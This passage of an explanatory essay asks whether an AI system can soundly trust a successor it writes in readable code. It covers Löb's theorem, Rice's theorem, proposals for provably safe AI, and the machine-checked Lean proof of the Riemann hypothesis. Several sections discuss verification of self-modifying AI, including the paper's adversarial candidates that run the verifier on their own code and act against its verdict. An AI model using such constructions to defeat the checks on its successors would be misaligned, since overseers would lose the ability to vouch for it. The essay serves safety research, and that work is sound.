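# Can an AI System Soundly Trust a Successor It Writes in Readable Code?

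## What it means to trust a successor whose code can be read

An AI system that can write software can, in principle, write its own replacement. In research on self-modifying AI, the original system is the parent, and the system it builds or becomes is the successor. Before it hands over control, the parent needs grounds for believing that the successor will pursue the right goal, because a more capable system with the wrong goal may be hard to stop.

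Those grounds may depend on what sort of thing the successor is. Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can point to where among the weights the goal is. A successor could instead be a program in readable code, which a person or a machine can inspect and reason about. Programmers have proved theorems about such programs for decades, and a parent might do the same for its successor. But in mathematical logic, Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 found limits on what a system of reasoning can establish about its own reliability. The same limits seem to apply to a successor that reasons as its parent does, however clear its code.

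### Reading, proving and trusting

In a small example of the problem, two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) start at 0. The goal is to set them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. An agent earns 20 dollars for doing so, earns nothing for leaving the registers alone, and loses 1,000 dollars for any other setting. An agent that is 98 per cent sure of its pair of numbers therefore does slightly worse, on average, by writing them than by doing nothing. A parent can set the registers to 2 and 6 itself, or it can build a successor to set them.

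The parent could do a sum like this without a successor, but the puzzle stands in for tasks that it cannot finish alone. For those tasks, the parent builds something smarter because it does not know the answer, so it has to approve the successor without working out in advance which numbers it will write. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) calls this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

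Suppose the successor searches possible proofs in order of length until it finds one showing that writing a particular pair of numbers meets the goal. It then writes that pair. The parent can do three different things with this program.

An AI system can read the code of the successor it writes. By reading, it can see which instructions are there, and would catch a stray line that writes 3 and 5 regardless of what the search has found. But reading the code does not establish what the program does on every run, and programmers can spend hours reading their own code without finding a bug.

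The AI system can prove a property of its successor's code, such as that no path through the program reaches the write instruction unless the program has first found a valid proof about the pair it has picked. This property covers all runs, including those nobody has tried, but does not determine which pair the successor will pick.

Alternatively, the parent can trust what the successor will later prove for itself. Under the property above, the successor writes only pairs it has *proved* right. To conclude that those pairs *are* right, the parent must also assume that whatever the successor proves is true, and this assumption has to cover proofs that do not exist yet. People rarely notice the assumption because "proved" implies "true" in ordinary speech, though not in formal logic. Much of the disagreement about readable successors stems from this step.

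Some successors never need the step. For example, a successor might go through the pairs one by one, check whether the two numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12, and write the pair only if both are true. The parent can prove that this program never writes a wrong pair, because the test in the code is the goal itself. This works when a few lines of arithmetic can check the goal. It is much less clear what those lines would be for a successor that has to run a laboratory or redesign a chip, and such a successor will probably have to choose its actions by reasoning.

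### Consistent theories and sound ones

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a rule has been applied correctly. A machine can therefore always decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof, even if the proof was very hard to find.

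The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, which a fixed scheme can code as numbers. PA can therefore express statements about what programs do and about what follows from which axioms, including its own.

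T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the statement φ, and T ⊬ φ means that it does not. □φ is a sentence in T's language that expresses that some number codes a T-proof of φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An exercise in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives an example, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The new axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound. But if PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, because deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving PA's consistency in PA, which Gödel showed is impossible.

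A successor that reasoned in this enlarged theory could lose the 1,000 dollars without contradicting itself. Suppose it considers a helper program that writes 2 in the first register, then searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and writes 6 in the second register if it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that the search ends, so it also proves that the helper leaves the registers at 2 and 6. In reality the search runs forever and the registers stay at 2 and 0. The parent therefore needs to know that the successor's theory is sound, at least for the statements on which the successor will act, and not just that it is consistent.

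Soundness is also harder to put into words. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language, so T has no single sentence for "everything T proves is true". The usual substitute is a family of sentences, one for each φ:

□φ → φ

This is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives the statement that T does not prove a contradiction, so the consistency of T is one of the schema's infinitely many instances.

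### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent theory containing elementary arithmetic proves its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem deals with the soundness schema one instance at a time. T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that T proves anyway:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because ¬□⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥ are logically equivalent. Both results require T to have mechanically recognisable axioms and □ to satisfy a few natural conditions on provability. PA and its consistent extensions with recognisable axioms meet these requirements, so adding more such axioms does not avoid either result.

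Even the simple example of the registers runs into this problem. Let φ be the statement 3 × 5 = 12. A parent that reasons in PA can refute φ by multiplying. For such a φ, the sentence □φ → φ says that PA contains no proof that 15 equals 12. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove. So the parent can prove that 3 and 5 are the wrong numbers, but it cannot prove in PA that a successor which acts on PA-proofs will never find a "proof" that they are the right ones. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* reports the same problem in a logical model of self-modifying agents, where naive designs leave an agent unable to justify obviously safe rewrites of itself. This problem is known in the literature as the Löbian obstacle.

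None of this makes PA doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Gödel's theorem concerns what one formal system can derive. For many theories, people can give a conclusive argument for consistency from outside the system. A slightly stronger theory, PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", proves PA's consistency in one line, though it cannot prove its own consistency. A parent with the stronger theory could therefore vouch for a successor with the weaker one, which is awkward if the parent hopes to build something smarter than itself.

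A successor's proof of its own reliability would give the parent no reason to believe that the successor is reliable, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

### Why Rice's theorem leaves room for proofs

Arguments that nobody can verify an AI system often rest on a different result, about programs rather than theories. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The property "never writes a wrong pair to the registers" meets both conditions.

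Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will ever write a wrong pair. For any program p, we could build a new program that first runs p, without access to the registers, and then writes 3 and 5. The new program writes a wrong pair exactly when p halts. The algorithm could therefore determine which programs halt, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function that marks each of a model's outputs as acceptable or not, and show that no verifier can tell for every model whether all its outputs would be acceptable. In their informal version, an adversary runs the verifier on its own code and then acts contrary to the verdict.

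Because Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, it rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, including those written to defeat it. A parent has an easier job because it chooses what to build and can discard every candidate it fails to prove safe. The program that adds, multiplies and compares has a proof a few lines long, which Rice's theorem does not rule out.

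Melo and colleagues also conclude that a designer can start with a finite set of parts and operations that provably preserve a property and build an infinite family of systems that all have it. In one of their constructions, the judge function runs inside the system and replaces any output that fails with a default that passes. For the registers, the default would be to leave them at 0. The construction works for any model that is guaranteed to halt, though they concede that writing the judge function is then the hard part.

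Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic and extends the argument to self-modification. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Putting a second general system in charge of the first doesn't solve the problem, because the same question then applies to the second. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

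That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A system that adopts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof of safety is not an arbitrary self-modifier, just as the adding program is not an arbitrary program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. The paper also discusses proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it is safe, but treats it as giving up generality, speed or exactness.

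A parent that insists on proofs will reject some successors that are safe but can't be proven safe. In the online exchange *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposes this rule for self-modification and finds the loss acceptable. The reply is that the rule is the obvious starting point for the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, and that the objection to it concerns later rewrites, not the loss of a few safe modifications. The rewritten system will go on to accept rewrites of its own, based on proofs that its parent has not seen.

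### Five answers

Researchers and engineers have taken five approaches to the problem. The first is to build successors in readable code, because a parent can then prove things about them that nobody knows how to prove about trained weights. Some object that readable source doesn't remove the problem of self-reference, since the parent can prove what the successor will do with a proof and still not know that what it proves will be true. The second approach is to keep one small proof checker fixed and require every new program or action to come with a certificate, a proof that the checker can examine, so that the parent trusts the checker instead of the successor's reasoning. The third is to change the logic so that an agent can approve its equal without contradiction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a fourth approach and replaces agents that must prove their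 actions good with agents that maximise expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents who reason in probabilities. The fifth is to rely on how the successor performs in tests instead of trying to prove it trustworthy.

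## The case for building successors in readable code

A parent can prove that the program that adds, multiplies and compares never writes a wrong pair, because the goal is a line in its code. Advocates of readable successors want as much of the successor as possible to resemble that small program. A parent that writes code can also choose a design that makes the proof easier, for example by separating the module that evaluates outcomes from the one that acts. Training doesn't offer this choice, because it adjusts all the weights at once to reduce error, and any goal that forms may be spread across millions of them.

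### Reviewed edits in place of training

*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes developing AI systems the way programmers develop other software. A language model writes a change to a program in plain code and submits it as a pull request. Human reviewers and other language models then read the change, test the module it touches, and accept or reject it. If the system later misbehaves, its developers can look up which change introduced the fault and why it was made, whereas training leaves no comparable record.

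The language model that writes the code would be a powerful trained network that nobody can vouch for. Segerie and Gédéon would therefore keep it confined to a lab and release only the readable code it writes, after an audit. People, rather than the model, would have to decide whether to trust this successor. Segerie and Gédéon would also stop the released system from learning further, which avoids the question of what later rewrites it would accept. They ask for code that people can follow, without proofs, and expect this to be orders of magnitude easier to get.

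The main evidence offered that such a process could go far is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human and used no deep learning until 2020. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528, a gain large enough that version 10 would be expected to score about 99 per cent in a match against version 1.0. The code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A program can evidently get much better without getting much longer, which matters if people have to read its code.

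Chess is an easy case for this method, though, because the rules are exact, a few numbers describe any position completely, and developers can test an edit by playing thousands of games. Even so, Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

Segerie and Gédéon also point to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing its own skills as short functions. Anyone can read the functions and see what the agent can do. They propose that, before the agent runs, reviewers go through all the functions and delete skills such as fighting humans.

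### Tegmark's conjecture

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also wants proofs. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge. People, with help from AI, would then write a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do. AI would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a network look too messy to verify.

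This plan requires a way to extract the network's knowledge. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that extraction becomes easier as networks become more intelligent. Cats can't write code at all, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into Python, and a system close to superintelligence should be able to turn a larger fraction of its knowledge into code that it can prove correct. If he is right, the most capable parents will also be the best at building readable successors, and the disadvantage of requiring readable code will shrink as the stakes rise.

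Cats and people are weak evidence for a trend, and people can export some kinds of knowledge much better than others. Most adults can explain long division, but hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face. Even if the fraction of knowledge that can be exported does rise, that may not be enough. Suppose one network has learned 1,000 things and can export 200 of them, while a later network has learned 100,000 and can export half. The fraction has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number of things that can't be exported has grown from 800 to 50,000. A readable successor to the later network would lack those 50,000 things, and some of them may be what made that network worth having.

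Tegmark has measurements of a related skill. When people supplied the specification, language models produced both a program and a valid proof for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those figures date from 2025, and proofs have rapidly been getting easier to produce. But nobody has a specification for what a network has learned when it can recognise a daisy.

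### Whether general ability comes apart into modules

Segerie and Gédéon's plan depends on an open question they call "non-connectionism scalability", which is whether a general, human-like system must be one densely connected network or could be built just as well from separate parts that people can explain. They think a convincing test would be a plain-code program that beats GPT-2, an early language model, or AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go.

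They roughly estimate how long such a program might be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, the program would be 100 million lines long, about the size of macOS. This estimate assumes that ten lines can capture a typical concept, which is close to the point in dispute.

They tested the idea with their own prototype, which picked out one class of flowers, mostly daisies, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They divided the flower into a head (petals and a central disk), a leaf and a stem, and trained tiny neural networks to detect the parts. The flower-head detector combined the petal and disk detectors using only 25 parameters and was right 85 per cent of the time. The leaf and stem detectors had 960 parameters each and were right about 90 per cent of the time. The full system reached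 76 per cent on a balanced set of pictures, where guessing would score 50. An ordinary network with three layers and 1,000 parameters reached 92 per cent.

Segerie and Gédéon could replace the system's petal detector with one they had trained separately, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. When the system misread a picture, they could trace the error to the disk detector rather than the petal detector. But every part was still a neural network, and they had to sort the training images by hand because language models were too unreliable at it.

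They sought money on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, to continue the work. In the discussion under their proposal, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon reported a more worrying result for anyone who hopes to trust such a system. Even a one-layer network can adapt to a part that has learned the wrong task, as happened in the prototype before they corrected it. The whole system can then score well while the module labelled "petal" detects something else, so good overall accuracy doesn't show that the labels are correct. Manifund lists the project, which aimed to rebuild a well-known image-recognition network in explainable parts, as not funded. One sympathetic commenter thought failure was the most likely outcome and that fully plain-coded systems were impractical for the kinds of AI people worry about most.

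Coding agents have since improved much, and the plain-code half of the idea now has better evidence. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write programs that play games without a neural network. After each attempt, Codex reviewed the logs and replays, edited the program and ran it again. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, successive versions scored 387, 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum. The 387-point version kept returning the ball, but along a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop in the replay and added a rule to aim slightly off whenever the score stopped rising for a while. Anyone can see what that rule is for by reading it, unlike a change to a neural network's weights.

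Weng's programs also matched the usual scores of trained networks on two simulated robots, one four-legged and one that runs. The four-legged robot's program looked ahead by testing movements in a copy of the simulator, so part of its skill came from a ready-made model of its world. Results across 57 Atari games were uneven. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of long exploration, one program earned 400 points by replaying a sequence of 86 moves almost blindly.

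Readable code is still weak at perception. Breakout's graphics are so simple that a program can find the ball and paddle by their colours, but photographs are far more complex. Weng writes that he cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python, and he suggests using small neural networks for perception alongside readable code for rules, memory and safety limits. None of his programs handles language. Plain code has therefore made progress on control problems with quick, clear feedback, but it still lacks the abilities that make today's AI systems general.

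### Readable training code and unreadable weights

AI systems already rely on a lot of readable code. A lab's training program specifies the network's architecture, the data, the loss function and the rule for updating the weights, and another program runs the finished network. A parent that wrote both programs could prove useful facts about them, for example that the update rule computes what it should, or that the network's output can reach the outside world only through one channel.

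Neither proof would settle what goal the network ends up with, because that depends on the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the knowledge in current language models as stored in "an inscrutable black-box form". The people who built the model can print out every weight, and each step of the calculation is simple arithmetic. But until someone can find the goal among those numbers, nobody can begin to prove anything about it. A present-day AI system that built its successor in the usual way could read all the source code and still not know what the successor was trying to do.

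A hybrid like Weng's would shrink the unreadable part without removing it. A robot might have a clear rule to stop when a person is in the way, but the rule fails if the network doesn't detect the person.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Even if general ability did fit into plain code, somebody would still have to read it. At ten seconds a line, Stockfish's 14,000 lines would take a working week, and a program of 100 million lines would take one person about 140 working years. Weng observes that length is only a rough guide, since 500 lines in clean modules can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. Faults can also hide in code that looks ordinary.

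An AI parent can read much faster than this, so the limit mainly affects people who want to check the parent's work. Segerie and Gédéon accept that the code might be too long for people to audit and would use AI systems to help, in which case people would have to trust those systems.

A recent mathematical proof shows how hard it can be to read code when a machine writes at length. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check proofs. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take 24 working years. According to Jay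 (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, only one of the files contained any comments. Volunteers trying to shorten the proof found that deleting unused code would remove about 8 per cent at most.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. One person could read that in five or six weeks at the same pace, but probably wouldn't understand much of it. Sernau's group also released an edition meant to be easier for people to follow, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one.

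Jay reports that no mathematician had read the rewritten proof all the way through when it came out. A few days earlier, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had posted a draft guide, written with the help of several AI systems, to the original proof. The draft was 265 pages long and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The rewritten proof is recent, and people may yet read all of it. But although the code was open to everyone and the problem was among the most famous in mathematics, machines finished checking the proof long before any person could have finished reading it.

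### Why nobody has to read the proof

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the original proof as correct without waiting for someone to read it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already carefully reviewed the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independently written programs then checked the steps of the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

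This works because a formal proof only has to show that a statement follows from the axioms, even if the proof is ugly, repetitive or far too long. The original proof and the 76,000-line version end in the same five theorems, so either is enough to establish that those theorems hold. Reading a proof would help a mathematician see *why* they hold. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check one.

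A program differs from a proof because somebody is going to run it. Two programs can meet the same specification and still behave quite differently in ways the specification doesn't cover. A parent might prove that its successor never writes a wrong pair to the registers, and the proof would still be valid if the successor also deleted every file on the machine. To rule that out, the parent must either find the extra instructions by reading the program or prove a stronger specification that forbids them. Lean source code is also a program, and it can take actions when a computer compiles it, so the communities that checked Alpöge's proof ran their checkers on an export that contained the proof and nothing executable.

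People also have to read the specification, because formal statements do contain mistakes, and a proof can be valid but prove the wrong thing. Sometimes this is a small job. The whole claim of the Riemann proof fits in two files, which rely on definitions that experts had already examined. Other statements are much longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives two examples. A recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. One of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the classification.

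Proof can save a great deal of reading when a specification is much shorter than the program it describes. For a successor of any size, the main advantage of readable code is that a machine can prove theorems about it, so people can concentrate on reading the theorems.

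## The case that reading the code does not remove the self-reference problem

A parent can prove that the program that adds, multiplies and compares never writes a wrong pair. The other successor searches for a proof and then writes the pair the proof is about. Its code is just as easy to read, but the parent can't prove the same theorem about it, at least not in the obvious way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explained why in 2013, in an argument that assumes the parent can fully read the successor's code.

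### What a perfect reading establishes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume that the parent knows the successor's source code exactly and that the successor will run as written, without compiler bugs or hardware faults. Both agents reason in the same theory T, which is at least as strong as PA, and both act only on proof. The parent will therefore build the successor only if T proves that doing so either meets the goal or changes nothing that matters.

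Let b stand for any pair of numbers, and φ(b) for the statement that writing b meets the goal. So φ(2, 6) is true and φ(3, 5) is false. By following the branches of the successor's program, the parent can prove this in T:

(1) For every b, if the successor writes b, then □φ(b).

It can also prove that the registers stay at 0 if the successor never writes anything. But to approve the successor, the parent needs this:

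(2) For every b, if the successor writes b, then φ(b).

The two statements differ only by a box. Statement (1) is about what the successor has proved, and (2) is about whether the numbers are right. To get from one to the other, the parent needs a third:

(3) For every b, □φ(b) → φ(b).

This is the soundness schema, applied to the statements the successor acts on. Reading the successor's source code does not help the parent prove (3), because (3) is a claim about T. The parent reaches this obstacle only after readable code has let it establish (1), which it could not do if the successor were a trained network.

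T does not prove (3). For 3 and 5, the instance amounts to the consistency of T, as it did with PA. Harder tasks may include actions that T can prove neither right nor wrong. Löb's theorem covers those too, since T proves □φ(b) → φ(b) only where it already proves φ(b).

This result is hard to accept. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed a researcher who had attended workshops on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fallenstein remarks that the designers trust proofs in whatever formal system the AI uses, since otherwise they would have given it a different one. It seems reasonable that the AI should trust those proofs too.

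The problem arises even when the successor isn't new or clever. Suppose the parent wants to replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one. It can prove that both routines return the same list for every input. But the rewritten agent will later act on proofs that nobody has found yet, and the parent again needs (3) to approve those actions in advance. The parent has the same problem with its own unmodified code, because it can't prove that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true.

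### Why the parent can't look ahead

With the registers, the parent can easily avoid this problem. The successor's search is a definite computation, so the parent can run it and see which pair it ends with. If that pair is 2 and 6, the parent can prove that the successor writes 2 and 6 and nothing else, without having to determine whether T is sound.

A parent that works out which action its successor will take has already done the successor's work, so the Vingean principle rules this out as a general method. In the formal argument, the words "for every b" express this principle. The parent may reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, but it may not rely on knowing which one the successor will take.

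Chess shows that such general knowledge is possible. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves it will play, because Stockfish picks moves that tend to win. The parent needs a general fact of the same kind about its successor. If the successor acts on proofs, the natural candidate is that its proofs are right. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver similarly writes that the first agent has to "globally affirm" the correctness of any judgement the second might make.

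The need to generalise grows with the length of the chain. In the exchange *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, Fallenstein asks how anyone could argue that the millionth system in a line is safe. The 999,999th system will have designed it on principles that the first system's builders don't understand. Those builders can't study the design, so they have to argue from its origin: the first system builds only safe systems, which build only safe systems, and so on. The first system isn't much smarter than its builders, so it needs the same argument. Each step of the argument infers that a system is safe from the fact that it was proved safe.

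Programmers who verify software today seldom have to make this step. A typical proof tracks the values of particular variables, for example to show that a counter decreases on every pass through a loop and so must reach zero. This works when the author can describe the program's behaviour in detail, but much less well when the program will invent its own methods.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

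The proof of Löb's theorem is short and uses only three facts about the box. For any statements α and β:

- If T proves α, then T also proves □α. A proof is a finite string, and T can carry out the computation that checks it.
- T proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β). Given a proof of "if α then β" and a proof of α, joining them makes a proof of β.
- T proves □α → □□α. This is the first fact again, proved inside T.

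It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers lets T express such a sentence, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own source code.

Suppose that, for some φ, T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

| Line | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | The choice of L |
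| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Line 1 and the first fact |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 2 and the second fact |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 3 and the second fact |
| 5 | □L → □□L | The third fact |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | Line 9 and the first fact |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for every φ and show only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. Line 7 uses the assumption to conclude that if L is provable, then φ is true. This is what L states, so T has now proved L, and φ follows.

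Let φ be 3 × 5 = 12. If T could prove that φ is true whenever T proves φ, then T would prove φ and be inconsistent. So the designers can't fix the problem by giving the agent an axiom that its theory, including the new axiom, is sound. An agent with that axiom could prove that any pair is right. It would write the first pair its search found a proof for, and would very probably lose the 1,000 dollars.

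The argument does not depend on arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads the box as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and shows that the same proof works in the usual logics of knowledge and belief. S5, a logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If it can also express sentences like L, the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The same failure occurs in KD45, the standard logic of belief, which assumes only that an agent's beliefs don't contradict one another.

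Logicians could avoid this by banning self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach thinks a ban would rule out too much, because people understand such sentences easily and game theory relies on them. The definition of common knowledge, for example, refers to itself, since a fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true and everyone in the group knows that it is common knowledge. He prefers to weaken the axioms. His result is good evidence that the obstacle is not specific to Peano arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that people ever face the obstacle, because it concerns ideal reasoners, who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and no person does.

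### A chain of weaker successors

T can't prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can. Let T+1 be T with this schema added as axioms, in the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". A parent that reasons in T+1 has statement (3) as an axiom, provided the box refers to proofs in T. It can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T. A parent that reasons in T+2, which adds the schema for T+1, can approve a successor that reasons in T+1, and so on up the hierarchy.

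Each successor must reason in a weaker theory than the agent that wrote it. If the first agent reasons in T+5, its successor can reason in T+4 at best, and the fifth successor can reason in T at best. An agent that reasons in T can't approve a copy of itself, only successors that reason in still weaker theories. This happens even though nothing has gone wrong and each agent was as honest as the one before it.

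Starting from an infinite level still gives only a finite chain of successors. The theory T+ω contains the axioms of T+1, T+2 and all the other finite levels, so a parent in T+ω can approve a successor at any of them. But it has to choose one, perhaps T+1,000,000, and from then on the levels go down as before. Logicians can continue past ω to ω+1, ω+2 and far beyond, using the infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, an agent at ω+3 can take three steps down to ω, and the next successor must be at a finite level.

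Each step down also removes some mathematical ability. The standard example is the Goodstein sequence. To make one, write a number using powers of 2, with any large exponents also written in powers of 2. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. If the first number is 4, or 2², the next is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60. The sequence keeps growing for a very long time but eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

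Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove this. PA can prove it for any particular starting number, and can also prove that it has a proof for each one. But it can't go from "for every n, there is a proof" to "for every n, it is true". The parent couldn't take this same step with its successor. PA+1 has the step as an axiom, so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

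A parent reasoning in PA+1 can prove that a program that computes Goodstein sequences until they reach 0 stops on every input. Its successor, reasoning in PA, can prove this for each input separately but can't prove it for all inputs at once, so it would have to reject a program that its parent had rightly accepted.

Few engineers will ever need that program, and losing one level would probably go unnoticed in most work. The limited number of steps is not a serious worry in itself either, because a designer can describe T+10¹⁰⁰ in a few lines and no machine could use up that many levels. The more serious problem is that an agent that follows this rule can never approve a successor that reasons in a theory as strong as its own, let alone a stronger one. Mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms when they find good reasons for them, and an AI system meant to become smarter than its designers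 might need to do the same.

### A different kind of self-reference

Self-reference causes another difficulty for a parent that vets successors, and it's easy to confuse with the Löbian one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) studies a gate that examines each proposed update to an agent and must always stop and either accept or reject it. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The paper then constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that scores no better than the current agent or rejects one that scores higher.

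No gate can therefore accept all improvements and nothing else. Moser and colleagues show that asking for less, such as finding just one improvement on a list, doesn't help, because whatever generates the list can include a candidate of this sort. Gates that make random choices fail too. The guarantees return if the gate runs every candidate on a finite list for a limited time and judges it by its score within that limit. But then every update in a series can raise the limited score while lowering the true score, which is a problem for a long chain of successors.

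They note that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, and that a cautious parent can handle both by rejecting the problematic candidate. In the Löbian case, however, the candidate is not designed to cause trouble and may be an exact copy of the parent, following the same rule. If the parent rejects that candidate for lack of a proof, it must also reject every other candidate that reasons in the same theory.

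### Whether finite machines escape

Real computers are finite, and no successor will examine infinitely many proofs. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which are enough for a finite universe and avoid the mathematical problems of infinite ones. For example, a successor might ignore any proof longer than a million symbols.

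Because of the limit, the parent could, with enough time, go through every string of up to a million symbols and confirm that none of them proves 3 × 5 = 12. This would prove in T that this successor will never find such a "proof". But the parent would have to do more work than the successor ever will, which defeats the purpose of building it. The parent needs a short general argument that proofs within the limit are reliable, whatever the limit is.

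Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs is an obstacle to trusting a successor, even one whose code is readable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the theorem. Roughly, suppose a theory can show that, for every large enough limit k, a proof of φ within the limit would make φ true. Then, for every large enough k, the theory does prove φ within the limit. So if φ is false, a sound theory can't show what the theorem assumes.

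The paper applies the theorem to actual programs, in a game where each player can read the other's code. One program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the bounded theorem shows that both searches succeed once k is large enough, so both copies cooperate, even though each search can succeed only if the other does. Löb's theorem helps here because the statement that the programs cooperate becomes true if they prove it. It doesn't help the parent with its registers in this way, because whether two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't depend on whether the parent proves it.

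### People manage without such proofs

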